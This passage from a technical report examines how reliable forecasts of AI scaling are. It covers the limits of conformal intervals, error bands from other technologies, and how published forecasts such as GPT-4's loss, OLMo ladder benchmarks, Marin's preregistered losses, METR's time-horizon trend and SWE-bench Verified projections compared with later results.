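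Bryant and Liu drew the resulting bands for several grids but did not report how many held-out runs fell inside. The bands were wider on the TinyStories grid, where every curve fitted poorly, than on the Chinchilla grid. For the seven larger Farseer runs, the Chinchilla form had a wider band than the two more accurate curves. A band's width therefore reflects the curve's past prediction errors, which the usual formulas do not include. Even if all seven runs had been independent and had fallen inside a band, that would show only that coverage was above 65%.

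### A longer extrapolation breaks the guarantee

The argument about ranks holds only if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This is the only condition, according to *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025), but it is hard to meet in scaling forecasts because the new run is by design larger than every run that produced the old errors. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that conformal prediction doesn't control what happens outside the range of the calibration data. The conformal guarantee is also an average over cases, so intervals can contain 99% of outcomes for short extrapolations and 81% for an equal number of long ones and still meet a 90% guarantee.

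The four-run example shows how the condition fails. The true curve has a floor, but the analyst fits a pure power law. The table gives the errors in log loss for fits to the first two, three and four runs. All the errors are negative because every forecast is too low.

| Runs in the fit | 10 times beyond the largest | 100 times beyond | 1,000 times beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | −0.029 | −0.084 | −0.162 |
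| First three | −0.046 | −0.110 | −0.193 |
| All four | −0.064 | −0.133 | −0.218 |

An analyst with four runs can observe only three of these errors, −0.029 and −0.084 from the first row and −0.046 from the second. Adjusting the forecast of 1.36 by the worst of them gives an upper limit of 1.48, but the true loss is 1.69. More runs over the same range would supply enough errors for a proper interval, but Bryant and Liu's procedure would yield none much larger than 0.08.

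Errors grow along each row, so the analyst could group them by distance and use only those from extrapolations over the same distance as the new one. This would help, but the analyst has no error from a thousandfold extrapolation. Errors also grow down each column, because the power law keeps falling while the true curve flattens, so a later fit does worse at the same distance. The analyst could extrapolate the growth in errors too, but that would require another curve with its own structural uncertainty.

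A sharp break beyond the largest run violates exchangeability more abruptly. All the calibration errors come from before the break, so conformal prediction, like the ordinary formulas, can give a narrow interval in the wrong place.

This limits what we can conclude from the 89.7% in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's simulation. They prove that their method reaches its target coverage on average for any fitted scaling law, but the proof assumes exchangeability. Coverage was probably good beyond the calibration range because the simulated errors there resembled those inside it. Errors on real losses might also stay similar over a modest extrapolation, but for a run a thousand times larger, the forecaster needs errors from other forecasts that extrapolated equally far.

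### Error bands from other technologies

Researchers who study technology costs have built intervals from such errors. They use hindcasts, which are hold-out tests that forecast from a past date, like Epoch's test of capability trends. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six equations on the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which cost falls as a power of cumulative production, performed best. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially with time, was close behind. Because production tended to grow exponentially, the two equations were hard to tell apart, and the choice between them mattered little.

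Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, used 53 technologies to work out how forecast errors grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so a surprise in one year shifts all later years as well. In the simplest version, a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly surprises, then

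variance of the forecast error = K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future surprises and the second from error in the estimated trend. With ten years of data, the typical error is about four times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead. Farmer and Lafond put all the errors on one scale by dividing each by the technology's volatility and by the expected growth in error with forecast distance. After also allowing for correlation between successive surprises, they found that errors from different technologies and distances followed nearly the same distribution. They could use this distribution to put an error band around a forecast for a single technology, such as solar panels.

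Pooled errors of this kind would include the effect of breaks at the rate they have actually occurred. A single scaling fit can't provide that rate, so the forecaster earlier had to invent it. The band would still be reliable only to the extent that past cases resemble the new one.

Some of the data needed to check this for AI already exists. For *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), Choshen, Zhang and Andreas collected results for 485 language models from more than 40 families. They fitted the Chinchilla form to the smaller models in each family and forecast the loss of the largest. At best, the typical error was about 4%, close to the variation of up to 3.5% that different random seeds can cause. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%.

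They report errors, not intervals, but some of their results show how error can grow with distance. In one test, Choshen and colleagues took the constants for model size from another study and estimated the rest within each family. For OPT, a family of models released by Meta, forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 15% when the largest fitted model had 30 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion and 37% when it had 8.7 billion. For another family, OLMo, the forecast for a 7-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter model was off by less than 1%. An interval for new forecasts would have to cover both kinds of family.

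To build an interval from errors on held-out runs, researchers would choose a fitting rule in advance, apply it to every family and group the errors by how far each forecast extrapolates. They would count families rather than checkpoints or runs, because errors within a family are correlated. With one error per family, a 90% interval needs at least 19 families at each distance. If 36 of 40 new families then fell inside the interval, its true coverage could still be anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

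Data would be hardest to find for extrapolations of a thousandfold or more in compute, since few public model families span that range under one recipe. Companies that fit curves to a series of small models before each large run produce the necessary pairs of forecast and result. They would have to release failed forecasts as well as successful ones, because a band built only from successes would be too narrow.

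## Did published forecasts contain what later large models did?

Most published forecasts for large AI models, including OpenAI's for GPT-4 and several more recent ones, are single numbers with no interval. Later results show how far off these forecasts were, but nobody can score them for coverage without an interval for the result to fall inside. Their errors are still useful because they come from long extrapolations, which most coverage tests lack. Some of the errors can also be traced to the functional form, a break in the trend or a changed training recipe.

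### GPT-4's loss and coding results

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the final losses of models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results.

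GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve. The GPT-4 report charts the result but gives no constants, error figure or interval. Even if OpenAI had published an interval that contained GPT-4's loss, that single hit would show only that coverage was above 5%. The result is still good evidence that a simple curve can predict loss accurately over a factor of 10,000 in compute when the training recipe stays the same. In the earlier four-run example, a power law without a floor failed at a tenth of that distance.

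OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests that check each answer. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI fitted

−mean of log(pass rate) = α C^(-k)

to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its forecasts before training finished. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups did almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

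OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval problems, which differs from the HumanEval score that companies usually advertise (67% for GPT-4). Averaging logarithms gives more weight to problems a model rarely solves. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a pass rate gives 30%. The method also requires pass rates high enough to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

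OpenAI does not explain why the forecast missed on the easiest group. The functional form is one possible cause, because the equation has no floor and lets the pass rate approach 100%. If the curve implies a pass rate of 98% and the model reaches 95%, the difference is only three points, but the quantity on the left of the equation is 2.5 times its forecast. A small rate of careless failures would therefore distort the forecast most on easy problems.

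The report also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, whose trend reversed. It tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well. A forecast that extended the trend from the smaller models would have got the direction wrong. OpenAI gives this as an example of a capability that is still hard to predict.

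### Benchmark scores from the OLMo ladder

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a "ladder" of 16 small models to forecast the benchmark accuracy of two much larger language models in the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo 2 family. The small models had 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and together took about 1% of the compute of the two targets. One target had 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens.

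Like Gadre's team, they forecast the loss first and then converted it into a score. They forecast the loss by fitting the Chinchilla form to the ladder models' loss on the correct answers to each benchmark's questions, and they converted it into a score with a fitted sigmoid.

The first step extrapolates far beyond the ladder in both compute and training tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, the two targets used roughly 80 and 190 times as much compute as the largest ladder run. They were trained on about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, while the ladder's ratios stopped at 200. The work on tokens per parameter showed that a fit can be reliable at the ratios used to fit it and poor at others.

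On four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Across all eight, the average errors for the two models were 3.8 and 4.2 points. The forecasts were least accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

The random choice of test questions is not enough to explain an error of that size. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Bhagia and colleagues note that the poorly predicted benchmarks were often those whose results vary more during training, which adds noise to the scores of both the ladder models and the target model. The recipe was the same throughout, so the remaining error must come from the constants or the form of the two curves. A forecaster could have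 anticipated some of this by checking how much each benchmark's score changed between neighbouring checkpoints of the small models.

The researchers also tried to forecast accuracy directly from model size and data, and missed by more than 30 points. However, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a direct forecast extrapolated better than the two-step method. They fixed the ratio of tokens to parameters and fitted a power law to the logarithm of accuracy, much as OpenAI had done with pass rates.

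The two results don't necessarily conflict. Bhagia's team needed an equation that worked across a wide range of ratios, including ratios beyond the ladder, while Krajewski and colleagues got their simple law by holding the ratio constant. Whether a forecast uses one step or two therefore matters less than which equation the single step uses and how far it has to extrapolate. Two-step forecasts also have a weakness, because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy and adds to any error in the sigmoid.

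### Loss forecasts registered in advance

OpenAI recorded its forecasts internally, so outsiders had to trust its account of when it made them. In 2026 Marin, a project that trains language models in public, began to register forecasts before the results existed. Its Delphi suite is a series of models trained under one recipe, with compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the registered forecast of the largest model's final loss was within 0.2% of the actual value, using runs with 300 times less compute. The card gives no interval for the forecast.

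This is the strongest published test of a loss forecast at such a distance, because the forecaster could not have adjusted the curve afterwards. But the 0.2% error is smaller than the suite's usual error. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for seven Delphi runs beyond the fitted range: three at 10^21 operations, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. The Marin team's earlier forecast had an average error of 0.0182 on these runs, which is 0.6% to 0.9% of a loss between 2 and 3. If both sources use the same measure of loss, the forecasts for the six smaller runs must have been off by about 0.02 on average, more than the forecast for the largest run.

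Errors normally grow with the distance of extrapolation, so the accuracy at 10^23 was partly luck. A forecast curve can cross the true one, in which case it is accurate at the crossing and less accurate on either side. The seven runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the three runs at each of the smaller budgets differ only in their random seeds. The test therefore covers only three scales, and the forecasts for all three were extrapolated from the same set of small runs.

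The choice of curve mattered a great deal here, even with one recipe. *Meta Models* fitted the Chinchilla form to 81 of the smaller runs and got an average error of 0.149 on the same seven held-out runs, about eight times that of the Marin team's forecast. One plausible reason is that some of the small runs were very lopsided, such as a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on only 7 billion tokens, while the held-out runs were close to the best size for their budgets. Fitting the lopsided runs too may make the equation less accurate for the runs that matter to the forecast. Some of the error could also come from the fitting procedure, as it did in Hoffmann's original fit.

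TabPFN, a neural network trained to fill in missing values in tables, was the most accurate method on average. It used details of each run's configuration to predict how far the run would depart from the Chinchilla fit. Its average errors are in the table.

| Runs | Average error in loss |
|---|---|
| Small runs, leaving out one budget at a time | 0.0044 |
| Held-out runs at 10^21 operations | 0.005 |
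| Held-out runs at 10^22 operations | 0.006 |
| Held-out run at 10^23 operations | 0.032 |

If the errors in the first row were normally distributed, a 90% interval for new runs based on them would extend about 0.009 on either side of the forecast. It would probably have contained most of the results at 10^21 and 10^22, but it would have missed the run at 10^23 by a wide margin. The recipe had not changed, and there was no sign of the coming miss in the small runs or the first six held-out runs. This is a real example of the problem with conformal intervals, whose calibration errors come from shorter extrapolations than the forecast.

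Marin later registered a forecast for a different kind of model, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (16 billion of 129 billion in this case). Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 about a month before the result, and that the actual loss was lower. The difference is still a forecast error, and without an interval nobody can judge whether it was larger than the team should have expected.

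### How fast should models grow?

Some influential forecasts were recommendations about how developers should divide a growing compute budget between larger models and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their scaling law that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. In 2022, Hoffmann's team put both exponents at about 0.5. For a budget 1,000 times larger, Kaplan's exponents give a model 155 times as large and 6.5 times as much data, while Hoffmann's give an increase of about 32 times in both.

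Hoffmann's team tested their advice by training Chinchilla. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about the same compute, had four times as many parameters (280 billion) and about a fifth as much training data (300 billion tokens). Chinchilla did better on most benchmarks. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla form gives Gopher a loss only 0.025 higher than Chinchilla's, or a little over 1%. But under the same equation, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

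One might suspect the functional form, since Kaplan's equation has no floor. Tomer Porian and colleagues tested other explanations in 2024 by first reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing one part of the procedure at a time. They traced the discrepancy to three choices:

- Kaplan's team left the model's final layer out of the compute count. This layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and it accounts for a large share of the work in small models.
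- They used the same number of warm-up steps for every run. Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises to its full value.
- They did not adjust the optimizer's settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, to suit each scale.

After Porian's team corrected all three, the exponent agreed closely with Hoffmann's. Hoffmann's team had suspected a different cause, the way the learning rate falls during training, but Porian's team found that it was not essential to the result.

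The warm-up shows how a training setting can change an exponent. At a small compute budget, the larger models get the fewest training steps, so a long warm-up hurts them most and makes the best model size look smaller than it is. At a large budget, every run is long and the effect fades. A line fitted through the best sizes is therefore too steep, even though each point is accurate for the models the team trained.

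Kaplan's exponent reasonably described how models behaved under his team's procedure, but it was a mistake to use it as a guide for models trained in better ways. Resampling the team's runs would not have exposed the problem, because the same settings affected all of them. Only new runs with different settings could have done so.

A "fixed recipe" can fix either the training settings or a rule for changing them with scale. Kaplan's team kept some settings the same at every scale, which made training less efficient at some scales than at others. The Delphi recipe uses a rule under which, for example, the learning rate falls as the number of training tokens grows. Using a rule keeps runs at different scales comparable, and it may be one reason Marin's curve extrapolated well. OpenAI likewise attributed its success with GPT-4 to optimization methods that behaved predictably across scales.

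### METR's trend after a year

METR's March 2025 estimate of a seven-month doubling time came with a published interval, unlike the forecasts for GPT-4 and Delphi. METR computed the interval by resampling tasks and refitting the same exponential trend. The estimate describes the past, but METR and many others extended it into the future, so it can be tested against later AIs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. The table projects that figure forward using a doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months. METR measured the later AIs on the larger task suite it introduced in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. The last column reverses a 55% increase for all three AIs to show roughly what the old suite would have given.

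| AI and release date | Forecast | Measured on the new suite | Rough equivalent on the old suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 104 minutes | 214 minutes | 137 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 158 minutes | about 360 minutes | about 230 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 191 minutes | 719 minutes | about 460 minutes |

Opus 4.6's measured horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was almost four times the forecast, or about 2.4 times after adjusting for the change of suite. Horizons would have had to double every 97 days to rise from 60 minutes to 719 in the 346 days between the two releases, or every 117 days with the adjustment. An interval centred on a doubling time of 207 days would have included the adjusted pace only if its lower end were 117 days or less, which is little more than half the central value.

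The measurement is imprecise. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, and dividing that by 1.55 to adjust for the change of suite gives 194 minutes, almost exactly the forecast. On this reading, Opus 4.6 alone can't prove the forecast wrong. The adjustment may be too small or too large, because a change of suite need not affect a stronger AI by the same percentage as GPT-5. The 11 hours 59 minutes already includes METR's March 2026 correction to its horizons, which fixed a mistake in the fitting procedure.

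Still, all three AIs were above the forecast, and the gap grew with each release, from a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 and then 2.4 after the adjustment. Measurement error shared by all three could explain a constant gap more easily than a growing one. The most likely explanation is that the trend had become steeper.

METR checked the functional form in 2025 by comparing the exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola. It reports that the exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than either. This was a sensible test of whether one curve could describe the whole period, but it could not rule out an exponential that changed slope near the end of the data.

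There were already faint signs of such a break. METR noted in its original paper that the trend might have sped up in 2024, which is where Epoch's later fits usually place the break. The shift to reasoning models, a change of recipe, may have been part of the cause. A forecaster who had relied on the few most recent models and used a four-month doubling time would have predicted about 7 hours for February 2026, close to the adjusted result.

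That choice is easier to defend now than it was in March 2025, when the faster trend was based on about a year of results. A short run of good releases can look like a permanent change of slope. A forecaster could instead have given each trend half the weight. The forecast would then have had one peak near 3 hours and another near 7, and most of its spread would have come from uncertainty about whether the slope had changed, which METR's interval did not include.

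### SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026

In February 2025 another group of researchers forecast scores for AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools and take many steps on their own. They backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models from a public leaderboard, then chose a two-step method that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and its benchmark score from that rating. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, are based on head-to-head comparisons.

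One of their targets was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from open-source projects, with tests that check whether an agent has solved them. The researchers forecast that by the beginning of 2026, general-purpose agents with little work put into the tools and instructions around the model would solve 54% of the problems, and the best agents would solve 87%. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it ignored recent gains from using more compute when running the model.

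The best-known result at that date was Anthropic's own figure of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, which was 6 points below the forecast for the best agents. With the same minimal set of tools given to every AI, Opus 4.5 scored about 74%, which was 20 points above the forecast for simple agents. The comparison is loose, since the forecasters may not have had a minimal agent of late 2025 in mind. It suggests, however, that the forecast was too high for the best agents and too low for simple ones. The forecast difference between simple and elaborate agents was 33 points, while the actual difference was about 7.

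The warning about conservatism therefore held for simple agents but not for the best ones. A change in training probably explains much of the forecast's miss on simple agents. Developers increasingly trained their models to use tools and work through software problems, so a model no longer needed an elaborate set of tools around it to do well. A forecast that adds a fixed benefit for those surrounding tools to a general measure of ability can't account for this change.

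The second miss may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than the abilities of AI. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them could score at most 84%, below the forecast of 87%. A curve that levels off at 100% has too high a ceiling for a benchmark with faulty tests.

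The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores rather than lower them. Nobody knows the net effect on the 80.9%, so the forecast error of 6 points is also uncertain. Epoch rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026. An interval based only on the fitted curves would not have accounted for these faults, even though they can change the result by as much as the forecast error.

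The backtest did not protect against any of this. It compared methods using ordinary language models and benchmarks that already had scores for those models, whereas the forecast was about agents on a different test. Backtesting can show that a method would have worked on similar past cases, but the researchers also had to assume that the relation between Elo ratings and scores would hold for agents on that test.

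### Which forecasts held

OpenAI's loss forecast held over a factor of 10,000 in compute, while METR's trend was already too slow after a year, so how far a forecast extrapolated doesn't by itself explain whether it succeeded. In the successful forecasts, the same team controlled the small runs and the large one, and it could keep the training procedure comparable across scales. Forecasts that depended on what other developers would do next lacked both advantages.

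This pattern comes from a handful of cases that differ in more than the recipe. The accurate forecasts are mostly of loss, which changes by a few per cent over a large range of compute, while the inaccurate ones are of time horizons, which can grow tenfold in a year. The OLMo ladder also had a fixed recipe, but its forecasts for half the benchmarks were poor.

These cases are also not a fair sample, because people remember forecasts that went badly wrong, and researchers write papers to explain them, as they did with Kaplan's exponent. Suppose 10 of 100 published forecasts miss. If people still discuss 8 of the 10 misses but only 9 of the 90 hits, forecasts will seem to fail almost half the time.

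Companies have the opposite incentive, because an accurate forecast makes them look competent and they can keep a failed one private. OpenAI chose which of GPT-4's results to describe, and outsiders don't know how many similar forecasts it made for other models. These two biases don't reliably cancel out, and they affect different kinds of forecast, since outsiders can check a public trend like METR's but usually don't see a company's internal loss forecasts. Some of the contrast between the successes under a fixed recipe and the failures across recipes may therefore come from who could publish them.
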